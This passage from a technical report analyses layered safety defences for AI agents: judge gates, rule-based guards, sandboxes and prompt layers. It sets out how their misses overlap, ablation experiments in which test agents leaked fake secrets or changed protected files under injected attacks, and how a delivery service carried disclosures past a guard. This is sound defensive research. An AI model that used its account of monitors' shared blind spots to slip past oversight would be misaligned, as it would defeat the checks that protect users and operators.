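The same formula works for judge gates. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are so obvious that every judge catches them, and each judge has an even chance of missing each of the other 20%. Each judge then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Multiplying the two judges' miss rates gives 1% for actions that both miss, but the actual figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. The judges have no special blind spot in common, since their errors are independent once we know whether an action is a hard one.

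Layers that work in different ways may find different actions hard. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each action for two kinds of layer, the excess over multiplication is their covariance:

P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is zero if actions that are hard for one layer are of average difficulty for the other. It is negative if they are easier than average for the other, and the stack then does better than multiplication predicts. This is the main argument for combining a rule-based guard with a judge instead of adding another judge.

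### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested the argument with the rule layer and four judge gates described earlier. They rated 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were labelled "block". The rule layer is a runtime guard made up of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a system Yang developed. Three of the judges were Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was GPT-5.5, according to the operator's records. The judges didn't see the written descriptions that came with the actions, because these often named the threat.

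A layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. If a review counts as a catch, two of the pairs performed as follows on the 560 harmful actions:

| Pair | Missed by each | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

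The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku but worked much better in combination with Opus. An operator choosing between them by their separate miss rates would have picked Haiku, which was the wrong choice for these actions.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g of the harmful actions, they would all miss a share gⁿ. Setting this equal to the actual joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

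n = ln P / ln g

For Haiku and Opus, both miss rates are 59/560, so g = 0.105. Their joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.052. The result is

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.32

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The same calculation for the rule layer and Opus gives 2.06, slightly more than the 2 expected if they were independent.

The lowest possible value depends on the miss rates, so a reader can't judge n without it. A stack's joint miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate of its most accurate layer, which means that

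n ≥ ln(smallest miss rate) / ln g

Yang calls this the floor. It is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates, as Haiku and Opus do, and rises as the rates move apart. Another layer tested, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it had a floor between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair would have looked like nearly two layers even if the list had caught nothing the judge missed. The actual values, between 1.91 and 1.97, are high only because the list is so weak.

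The difference between rules and judges appeared in every pair, whichever way reviews are counted:

| Pairs | Reviews count as caught | Reviews count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and a judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

With reviews counted as missed, all four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. Using different companies' models made little difference. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge and tested it on two of the three sets of actions. Paired with each of the others, it was worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

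These patterns were more stable than the miss rates behind them. When Yang collected the Claude judges' ratings again with fixed model versions, Opus missed 72 harmful actions, compared with 48 in an older collection recorded as using the same version. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was still worth 1.88 to 2.18, counting reviews as missed.

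### What an extra layer catches

The number of equivalent layers describes how errors overlap, but it doesn't tell an operator how many more attacks a new layer would stop. Yang measured this directly. Each judge in turn was left out, which gives four different stacks of three judges, and Yang counted how many of each stack's joint misses another layer would have caught:

| Layer added to three judges | Missed on its own | Extra catches, reviews as missed | Extra catches, reviews as caught |
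|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 | 3 to 22 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 17 to 28 | 3 to 22 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 | 0 to 21 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

(The separate miss rates count reviews as missed.)

The extra cloud rules added nothing to these stacks, even though they cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%. Nearly all the harmful actions they newly caught came from one set of cloud-related tests, and each of the four judges had already caught all of those. The rules might still help a team with no judge gate or a weaker judge. The result covers only one set of rules, so it doesn't show that rule updates are generally redundant.

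The cloud rules also expose a weakness in counting equivalent layers. On the cloud-related tests, adding them lowered the count for the rule layer and Haiku from 2.03 to 1.81, although the pair missed the same two actions as before (with reviews counted as caught). The rule layer now missed fewer actions, so multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicted fewer joint misses, and the two that remained looked like a greater overlap. A team that tried to maximise the count could therefore reject a harmless improvement. The number of joint misses is a better measure of whether the stack has become safer.

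### When a judge asks for review

Some results depended heavily on whether reviews counted as catches. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, while the other layers sent between 2 and 17. Counting these as catches gave it a miss rate of 1.4%, by far the lowest of any layer. Counting them as misses raised its miss rate to 9.8%, close to those of Haiku and Opus.

Yang found that this choice "reversed" five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that often asked for review:

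- GPT-5.5 changed from an exceptional judge to an ordinary one.
- Its errors changed from being the least correlated with other judges' errors to being about as correlated as the rest.
- The rule layer with a judge beat two judges significantly in all 12 comparisons on one set of tests, instead of 6.
- A fourth judge added 13 blocked actions to the other three, instead of 21 catches, because GPT-5.5 had only sent the other 8 for review.
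- The apparent advantage of combining judges from different companies shrank by half.

Some of these are changes of degree rather than complete reversals, but they are large enough to affect which layer a team would buy.

When the judge refers an action to a person, the right way to count the referral depends on what happens next. It is a catch if someone promptly examines the action and decides correctly, and a miss if nobody is available and the system eventually lets the action through. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so couldn't determine which count applies to a particular deployment. Publishing both counts lets an operator use the one that fits.

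### Why the judges miss the same actions

How to reduce the judges' overlap depends on whether it comes from hard actions or from shared blind spots. Using a different kind of model might remove a blind spot, while judging an ambiguous action might require more information about what the user wanted.

To separate the two explanations, Yang needed a measure of how hard each action was. For every pair of judges, Yang used the errors of the remaining layers. If the other judges also missed an action, it counted as hard. Yang then compared the pair's joint misses with what independence would predict among actions of similar difficulty. The share of the excess joint misses that difficulty explained depended on which layers supplied the difficulty scores:

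| Layers used to score difficulty | Reviews count as caught | Reviews count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Neither row gives the true share. If all four judges share a blind spot, the other two will also miss those actions, and the calculation will count the blind spot as difficulty. Adding the rule layer makes the difficulty score less accurate, because the layer's errors are only weakly related to which actions are hard for judges. Identifying the share would require an independent measure of difficulty, or an assumption that supplies one.

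Yang also tested whether concealed commands, such as encoded ones, were a possible blind spot. Pairs of judges jointly missed actions that used concealment less often than other actions of similar difficulty. This is evidence against concealment as the explanation, but it is not strong, because no pair jointly missed more than three such actions.

### No detected correlation is not independence

The results do not establish that the rule layer's errors are independent of the judges' errors. The correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant for any of the four judges, but there may be too few joint misses to detect one. The rule layer and Opus jointly missed only 7 actions, and the 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. At the upper end, they would miss almost twice as many actions together as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts.

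Yang tried to show independence with an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any sizeable association. The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge misses it with the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, the whole 90% interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2, a standard Yang set before running the test but after seeing results from an earlier collection.

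None of the four pairs met this standard. The interval for the rule layer and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, compatible with anything from a helpful negative association to a very strong positive one. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly associated, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang therefore discarded that test and concluded only that the study had detected no association.

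The difficulty grows as systems become safer, because joint misses become rarer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A team can't claim a joint miss rate of one in a million by multiplying two rates of one in a thousand, unless it has some other good reason to believe in independence.

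### Actions the rules were not written for

The main results also combine three sets of actions on which the rule layer performed very differently. Its developers had tuned it on one set and added rules after finding gaps in another, and it missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each. On the third set, which covers cloud services and other areas outside its rules, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if its errors were independent of the other layer's, it would let through about half of what the other layer missed. When paired with a judge on this set, the rule layer still scored between 1.75 and 2.05 equivalent layers, but its floors were between 1.54 and 1.73. The 87 actions were too few to distinguish it clearly from another judge.

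Yang also tested the layers on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky computer commands from another team. On the 558 commands that all the judges rated, the rule layer missed 77%, and the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. To compare these results with the main ones, Yang placed each pair on a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is what multiplication predicts:

| Pairs | Yang's three sets | RedCode-Exec |
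|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

(Reviews count as missed throughout.)

Adding the rule layer to a judge still worked better than adding a second judge, but the rule layer's errors were no longer close to independent of the judge's. The near-perfect multiplication of miss rates in the main results therefore seems to depend partly on having rules that suit the actions. The advantage of a rule layer over a second judge is better supported, but the evidence for it comes from only one rule layer and a few general-purpose chat models. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapts actions to get past the layers, and such an attacker could directly target the actions that both layers miss.

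### The earlier study of seven defences

Yang compares these results with *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, an earlier chatbot study by Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026). They gave an automated attacker 100 harmful requests and had it search for wordings that would get past each of seven defences, including filters for unusual text, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a separate guard model. In all 15 pairs they could measure, the defences tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical failures. Yang's pairs of judges had correlations from 0.33 to 0.60 when reviews were counted as misses, which looks like a close match.

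The match became less informative when the team reworked the study as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, whose result for an assembled stack appeared in the previous section. The researchers report that an earlier version had a fault in its random numbers. If two defences neither blocked a prompt nor changed the attacker's search, the attacker could repeat the same search against both, which would make the defences appear to fail together.

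The reworked study gave every search its own random numbers and added a control, in which the researchers attacked the model three times with no defences and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between these attacks averaged 0.620. With defences in place, the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the control average, while the three control values differed by up to 0.094. So the study found no pair of defences whose failures were more correlated than the results of two attacks on an undefended model.

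This doesn't mean the defences were independent. Most of them barely changed the result, and the attacker succeeded on about 74% of requests with or without them. Multiplying the attacker's success rates against the six defences other than the guard model predicts that only 14% of attacks get through all six. But that calculation treats the requests the model refuses anyway as new attacks stopped by each defence. Alotaibi and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the requests accounts for 71% of the correlation between these defences on this model, and for 34% on a second model that refuses more readily.

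Counting the requests that had defeated all six defences separately gave a higher predicted attack success rate, 47.3%, but the assembled stack again did worse than predicted, letting through 57.3% of attacks. The best single defence had let through 64.7%, so the stack achieved less than half of the improvement that a team would have calculated from the separate tests. The stack also refused more legitimate requests than expected. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven defences when tested separately, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone.

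The random-number fault couldn't have affected Yang's study, because every layer rated the same fixed text. For the same reason, the study couldn't detect the problems that appeared when Alotaibi and colleagues ran their defences together. Yang and Alotaibi's team both recommend testing the assembled stack, and the difference between 47.3% and 57.3% is the best evidence here for doing so.

### What a joint miss can't explain

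A count of extra catches, like the credits in a log, can be read causally only if a block ends the case and the new layer doesn't affect what the agent proposes. This reading works reasonably well for a guard or a judge that rates finished proposals. It doesn't work for a prompt layer, which changes the proposals themselves and so has no fixed list of actions to rate. A sandbox has a similar problem, because its effect may depend on what a command does when it runs.

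The number of equivalent layers is even less informative about causes. The value of 2.06 for the rule layer and Opus would be the same if the two swapped miss rates. It can't show which layer provides more of the protection, or what an agent would do after either one blocked it.

Switching the entire stack on and off measures its total causal effect on a live system, but doesn't show why that effect occurs. In *NRT-Bench*, the benchmark set in a simulated industrial plant, turning on all the guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-mini ran the plant. In the same test conditions, it increased attack success by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. *NRT-Bench* suggests that the guardrails check recognisable structures, such as formal requests for action, and that Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails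 protected Haiku less, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them on. Finding out which guardrail caused the increase would require switching each one on and off separately.

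## Does each test condition change only the layer it names?

Switching a layer on and off shows what that layer does only if the switch changes nothing else. The software tested in a results-table row labelled "sandbox" or "both" often contains more than the bare agent plus the named layers. A treatment is bundled if a condition changes several components together and its label names only some of them. The measured difference is then the joint effect of all the components that changed.

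Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks what they think of democratic institutions. A therapist calms the uncivil chatbot down, while an internet troll provokes it further, so people assigned to the same chatbot meet different levels of incivility. The study identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of incivility. Likewise, even a perfectly run comparison of defence layers identifies the effect of the assigned test condition, but not the effect of the layer it names.

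### A guard that seems to make a sandbox worse

Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent, run on one small local model, with a runtime guard and a sandbox. Their pilot had seven attack tasks and four benign ones, and a larger set had 18 and 12. They ran each task twice under five configurations, for 110 runs in the pilot and 300 in the larger set. A run counted as harmful if a fake secret reached either of two test servers, if anything reached the unapproved server, or if a protected file changed. They checked this from the requests the servers received and the files left afterwards, not from the controls' own logs.

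| Configuration | Pilot: harmful attack runs | Pilot: benign runs completed | Larger set: harmful attack runs | Larger set: benign runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Both, with delivery service | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| Both, with delivery service and content check | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

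The first four rows look like a two-by-two factorial design. In the pilot, the guard prevents five harmful runs without a sandbox (−36 percentage points) but appears to cause two with a sandbox (+14 points), an apparent interaction of +50 points. The larger set shows the same pattern, with six harmful runs prevented without a sandbox and four added with one. A reader who takes the fourth row to mean "both defences" would conclude that a team with a sandbox should not install a guard.

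But the fourth row also adds a delivery service, the "mediator" that sends approved web requests from outside the sandbox. Write Y(g, s, d) for the share of harmful runs, where the three switches are the guard, the sandbox and the delivery service. The difference between the third and fourth rows is

Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,1,0) = [Y(1,1,0) − Y(0,1,0)] + [Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,1,0)]

The first bracket is the guard's effect behind the sandbox, and the second is the delivery service's effect once both controls are on. In the pilot they add up to 2/14, but they can't be estimated separately because neither set of runs includes Y(1,1,0). The delivery service would account for the whole increase if that configuration had no harmful runs, and the guard would account for it if there were two.

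The saved requests make the first explanation much more likely. In both harmful pilot runs, the delivery service sent the secret to the approved server. The guard had approved the request based on its destination, and the guard-only configuration failed on the same task. In the larger set, there were four disclosures and two changes to protected files with the guard alone, and four disclosures and no file changes with the combined configuration. It looks as though the sandbox stopped the file changes that the guard missed, while the delivery service carried out the disclosures. This is a good explanation of how the harm happened, but it is inferred from the records, and the missing configuration was not measured.

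The service also restored all the uploads that the sandbox alone had blocked, two in the pilot and twelve in the larger set.

The last two rows differ only in the content check, so comparing them does isolate its effect. The check refuses any web request that contains a complete line from the file of secrets. With the check, harmful runs fell from two to none in the pilot and from four to two in the larger set, with no loss of benign utility. The two remaining harmful runs were repeats of the same task.

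### More than a sandbox

The "sandbox" row also combines two defences: early checks that refuse web requests and any write whose path names a protected file, and behind them a container that cuts off the network and makes the protected files read-only. In the sandbox-only configuration, the checks stopped web requests before they reached the network boundary, but the log recorded the refusals under the sandbox's name. The zero harmful runs are therefore a result of the checks and the container together. Even the "neither" configuration ran inside an ordinary container, so all the effects are relative to that container, not to an agent running directly on someone's machine.

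A separate set of 72 runs gives some evidence about the container itself. These runs included writes to protected files that the early checks didn't recognise. The files changed under "neither" and under the guard alone, but the container blocked the writes in every configuration with a sandbox. For those writes, the container adds protection that doesn't depend on the early checks.

The opposite problem occurs if an ablation leaves part of a layer running, which can make the layer look less important than it is. *WebAgents* (2026), which describes a system for packaging and running agents, reports ablations of the system's checks. Switching off verification leaves some checks on package format, and switching off runtime controls leaves the workflow checks that happen before a run. The paper warns that the remaining detection "does not imply protection after all checks of that type are removed".

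### The missing configuration

Singh and Srinivasa later ran the configuration missing from the pilot, using different software. The sandbox was a product called OpenShell, and the guard was SafeAgents, which combines a rule-based scanner with a judge gate. They ran six attack tasks and two benign ones twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 80 runs. This follow-up left out the early checks, so the labels on its sandbox rows are more accurate than the pilot's.

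| Configuration | Harmful runs | Scored attack runs | Possible range out of 12 | Benign runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 12 | 10 | 4/4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 | 8 | 4 to 8 | 4/4 |
| OpenShell | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Both, no delivery service | 0 | 9 | 0 to 3 | 2/4 |
| Both, with delivery service | 2 | 7 | 2 to 7 | 4/4 |

With the guard and sandbox on and the delivery service off, none of the nine scored attack runs was harmful. When the service was also on, two of seven were. In the pilot, this harm had seemed to come from the guard.

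Twelve attack runs have no score because the judge gate failed to return a usable verdict. SafeAgents blocks a call when this happens, but Singh and Srinivasa treat the outcome of the whole run as missing. All twelve are in the three configurations with SafeAgents, since the others have no judge. Dropping them would be a mistake, because the judge only sees calls that the scanner has already flagged. The remaining runs are therefore a selected group, and the results 2 of 7 and 0 of 9 may describe different mixtures of attacks.

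### Bounds for the unscored runs

The range in the table comes from filling in the missing outcomes in the two most extreme ways. The configuration with the delivery service had 2 harmful runs out of 12 if every unscored run was harmless, and 7 if every one was harmful. The true count is within this range, whatever caused the runs to go missing. According to *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), trial analysts almost always calculate the result least favourable to the treatment, and adding the most favourable result gives the full range.

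The smallest possible effect is the first configuration's minimum minus the second's maximum, and the largest is the first's maximum minus the second's minimum. For the delivery service, these are 2 − 3 = −1 and 7 − 0 = +7 runs out of 12. The service might have reduced harm by up to 8 percentage points or increased it by up to 58, so the totals alone don't establish the direction of its effect.

Other effects keep the same direction under any assumption about the unscored runs. Without a sandbox, SafeAgents prevented between 2 and 6 harmful runs out of 12. The interaction between SafeAgents and the OpenShell sandbox, calculated using only the configuration without the delivery service, is between +2 and +9 runs out of 12. A positive interaction means the two controls overlapped, but this was almost guaranteed because the sandbox alone left no harmful runs for SafeAgents to prevent.

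The range for the configuration with the delivery service is 5/12, or 42 points, wide because five of its twelve attack runs are unscored. Unlike a confidence interval, it would stay just as wide after a thousand more runs if the same share went unscored. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, uses the term "partially identified" for a quantity that can only be bounded in this way. It reports that the statistician Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative, before Manski applied the idea to causal effects in 1990. Bounds on a causal effect that use no assumptions often include zero, as they do for the delivery service here.

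Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For a configuration with no harmful runs, Singh and Srinivasa calculate that the underlying rate of harmful runs could be as high as 19% with 14 runs and 8% with 36, at 95% confidence. Even these limits are probably too low, because the calculations treat the runs as independent and they are not.

Knowing more about the missing runs would narrow the range. Singh and Srinivasa sent all 18 inputs that had reached the judge back to it. With the original limit on output length, the same twelve failed. With a higher limit, the judge returned a "block" verdict for all 18. This suggests that the true counts are nearer the lower end of each range. But an agent can try again after a block, so the replay can't show how each run would have ended, and Singh and Srinivasa are right to leave the scores missing.

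Whether the scores for the twelve failed runs need to be missing depends on the question. Those runs do not show how well SafeAgents works when its judge works. But for an operator who runs SafeAgents exactly as configured, a block caused by an error still counts, and the runs could be scored by what the test servers received.

### Changing only the delivery service

Twelve further runs come closest to isolating the delivery service. They used one attack task and its benign counterpart, kept both controls on throughout, and were all scored. Without the service, neither attack run disclosed the secret and neither benign upload arrived. With it, both attack runs disclosed the secret and both uploads arrived. One attack task in the 80-run follow-up gave the same result in both of its repeats, on calls that never reached the judge. For this task, we can say that turning on the delivery service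 caused the disclosures.

The same twelve runs included a third condition, in which the service would deliver only a few exact, pre-approved messages. This stopped both attacks but also both benign uploads. The condition combined a rule about content with a rule about format, and the benign messages failed because of a harmless difference in how the agent wrote a line break. Their failure therefore doesn't show that checking content blocks legitimate work. Singh and Srinivasa ran four more tests with a version that accepted equivalent formats. Both uploads went through and both attacks still failed. This demonstrates that a content check can stop attacks without blocking legitimate work, but it isn't evidence that content checks generally do so, because they designed this version after seeing the failures and it permits only one fixed message at one destination.

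All of these numbers come from one small model and attacks written by Singh and Srinivasa, with two repeats per task. The attacks did not adapt to the defences. An earlier pilot gave almost the same results, as did two earlier 300-run sets, each with 12, 6, 0, 4 and 1 harmful runs out of 36 for the five configurations. These used the same tasks and the same kind of model, so the agreement shows that the results are repeatable but is little evidence about other agents. In describing the earlier pilot, Singh and Srinivasa call the differences between configurations descriptive, not causal. That is more cautious than necessary for the content check or the twelve runs on delivery, but it is right for the comparison of "sandbox" with "both".

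### Extra controls at the top of a lattice

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* has a similar difficulty in a simpler setting. Its four servers, which the paper calls a defence lattice, are small programs that imitate a chatbot application. A scanner sends them 17 test attacks covering five categories from a list of LLM security risks kept by the OWASP community. Each piece of evidence that an attack worked counts as a finding. Ten repetitions gave identical counts:

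| Category of finding | No defences | Refusal filter | Resource limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

"Excessive agency" here means that anyone can reach the application's list of tools without logging in. Besides the filter and the limits, the full stack requires a login for the tool list and removes credentials from text. The paper argues that if a finding disappears only in the full stack, these two extra controls must have removed it. That doesn't follow, because none of the four servers has just the filter and the limits, which together could in principle have removed the six findings.

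The conclusion is still almost certainly correct, because the servers are simple programs with known code, and the login requirement affects the tool list while the filter and the limits do not. But the evidence for crediting the login comes from the code, not the table. A fifth server without the two extra controls would have tested the conclusion directly, and a sixth could have separated the effect of the login from that of removing credentials.

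The server with resource limits also combines several changes. It caps response length, allows only one model and refuses more than five requests a second from one address. The table shows that these limits reduced the jailbreak and prompt-leak categories to zero, although the paper credits the refusal filter with closing them. None of the limits can recognise a jailbreak, but the scanner sent its attacks quickly from a single address, so the server rejected many of them for exceeding the rate limit.

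A second experiment in the same paper, with 60 attack prompts, shows how much this mattered. When the prompts arrived in quick succession, the servers with a rate limit appeared to block at least 98% of them. With a short pause between requests, the server with only resource limits blocked none. The rate limit did cause the findings to disappear, but only when the attacker sent prompts without pausing.

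### The case for measuring bundles

Operators rarely install one layer at a time, so it is reasonable to question the need to separate them. A hospital that installs a complete defence system, for example, mainly needs to know what the layers do together. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a system for healthcare agents, which combines an isolated environment, a proxy that keeps passwords away from the agent, network restrictions and labels on untrusted text. It describes the labels as the weakest of the four and relies on the other three to limit the damage if an agent follows an injected instruction anyway. *SecPO* (2026) trains models to resist prompt injection, but states that real systems also need detectors and sandboxes.

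Researchers who design trials of health apps take the same view. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) advises that an experiment need not test every component, since some are necessary for the rest to work. In one of its examples, every participant received an app with an aquarium game. The trial could still measure the effects of the other components, but readers need to interpret them as effects in an app that includes the game.

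On this view, Singh and Srinivasa's fourth row is useful but needs a better name than "both". The delivery service sends what the guard approves, so the two belong together, and it isn't clear what the service should send without a guard. In the pilot, adding the pair to a sandboxed agent restored every upload and added two harmful runs out of 14. A team with a sandbox and broken uploads needs this comparison. But if a team's agent never uploads anything, the team has no use for the service and can't learn from this row what a guard would do.

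A precise name must also identify the version of the defence. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on causal inference in health research, gives the example of a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week, some on hills and others on flat ground. If the two kinds of ride affect weight differently, "cycling" has no single effect. SafeAgents raises the same problem. In a separate comparison of 24 runs, Singh and Srinivasa used SafeAgents with the scanner switched off, and both attacks that sent a secret to the approved destination succeeded with or without SafeAgents. The 80-run follow-up used the scanner and the judge, so the two comparisons tested different defences under the same name.

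*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carefully distinguishes two versions of a runtime guard that checks where the data in a tool call came from and whether the user authorised the call's effects. The strongest guarantees apply to a version that checks the final call again before running it. All the experiments use the other version, which can restore some blocked calls and repair others without that final check. The low attack success rates were therefore measured on this second version. A team that installed the stricter one might see fewer attacks succeed but also more legitimate calls blocked.

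A team that wants to measure the effect of a single layer can switch off only that layer and check whether anything else still blocks the attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) runs each attack with its full defence and again with only the relevant component off. In four of its sets of attacks, every attack succeeded with the component off, so nothing else in the system was stopping them. In the other sets, between 55% and 80% succeeded, because another check still blocked some attacks. The paper reports that remaining protection separately from the effect of the component that was switched off.

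## Dividing an effect along the path from prompt to action

A clean switch gives a layer's total effect but doesn't show how the layer produces it. A prompt layer might work because the agent proposes fewer unsafe actions, or because the judge gate catches more of the ones it still proposes. A team that plans to replace its gate needs to know which, because an effect that depends on the old gate may disappear with it.

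### A gate that seems to get worse

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 attacks, a team adds a prompt layer in front of a judge gate and leaves the gate alone:

| | Prompt layer off | Prompt layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 400 | 100 |
| Proposals the gate catches | 320 | 50 |
| Proposals the gate misses | 80 | 50 |
| Gate's miss rate | 20% | 50% |

Successful attacks fall from 80 to 50, but the gate's miss rate more than doubles. Someone who looked only at the miss rate might conclude that the prompt layer had made the gate less effective.

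The gate may not have changed its decision on any proposal. Suppose the prompt layer prevents 300 of the unsafe proposals and leaves the other 100 unchanged. Without the prompt layer, the gate missed 50 of those 100 (50%) but only 30 of the 300 (10%). The prompt layer mostly removed proposals that the gate would have blocked, so the ones the gate misses now make up a larger share of what reaches it.

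This is selection after treatment, because the miss rate covers only the attacks that reach the gate, and the prompt layer affects which attacks those are. Random assignment of the prompt layer would make two groups of 1,000 attacks comparable, but it wouldn't make the 400 and the 100 that reach the gate comparable. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for an intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the result. The bias can also make a gate look better than it is, if the prompt layer prevents the hard proposals.

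The rates at each stage are not the effects of the layers either. If a block ends the attack, and every unsafe proposal succeeds when there is no gate, the gate prevents 320 attacks on its own but only 50 behind the prompt layer. A report that the prompt layer prevents 75% of unsafe proposals and the gate catches half of the rest would be correct, but a reader who planned to remove the prompt layer would badly underestimate how many attacks the gate would then prevent.

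The prompt layer could also produce these totals by changing the wording of the remaining proposals so that the gate is more likely to approve them, perhaps by leading the agent to add a justification. To check, the team can run the gate on the two proposals that the same attack produced with and without the prompt layer.

### Direct and indirect effects

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. They call blood pressure the mediator, and the study of such paths mediation analysis. For the agent, the mediator is the proposal. Write M(p) for the proposal the agent makes with the prompt layer off (p = 0) or on (p = 1), and Y(p, m) for whether the attack succeeds when the layer is at p and the proposal is m. The other layers stay fixed. Averaging over attacks and counting a fall in success as positive,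 the effects are:

| Effect | Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) | The layer, and the proposals with it |
| Controlled direct | Y(0, m) − Y(1, m) | The layer, with every proposal set to m |
| Natural direct | Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0)) | The layer, with the proposals the agent makes without it |
| Natural indirect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) | Only the proposals, with the layer on |

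Pearl's *Direct and indirect effects* calls the natural effects "descriptive" because they concern how causes act under natural rather than experimental conditions. The natural direct and indirect effects also add up to the total effect. In the hypothetical case, the gate reads only the proposal, so it gives the same verdict on the same text whatever the prompt. The natural direct effect is therefore zero, and all 30 prevented attacks come from the change in proposals.

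The division is harder if the gate also reads the prompt layer. Suppose the layer is a warning that both the agent and the gate see, and that the warning makes the gate stricter. The number of successful attacks out of 1,000 might be:

| | Gate without the warning | Gate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the warning | 80 | 40 |
| Agent with the warning | 50 | 20 |

The total effect is 60. If we change the gate first, 40 comes from the gate and 20 from the proposals. If we change the proposals first, 30 comes from each. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) sets out both versions and notes that they agree if the treatment and the mediator do not interact on the additive scale, and generally differ otherwise. As with Shapley values, more data would not settle which split to report.

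In medicine, it may not be possible to fill in the table. Two of its cells combine an agent in one condition with a gate in the other. The medical equivalent is giving a patient the drug while holding her blood pressure at the level it would have had without the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient takes both the drug and the placebo at different times, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

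The usual extra assumption is cross-world independence, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states, in this notation, as Y(p, m) being independent of M(p′). Knowing what the agent would propose under one setting must not help predict how a given proposal would fare under the other. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), researchers can't enforce this assumption by randomising or falsify it with data.

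The standard calculation also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the original case, the difficulty of the attack influences both, and the calculation can go badly wrong. If an analyst records only whether each proposal is unsafe, they will estimate what would happen with the prompt layer off but the proposals as they are with it on by applying the gate's miss rate with the layer off, 20%, to the 100 proposals made with it on. This gives 20 successful attacks, so the analyst reports that the layer prevented 60 attacks by reducing proposals and caused 30 by weakening the gate. The true figures are 30 and 0, because the gate misses 50 of those 100 proposals. Separating the attacks into easy and hard ones beforehand would have given the right answer, but only if the team could tell which were which.

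### Saved proposals and forced verdicts

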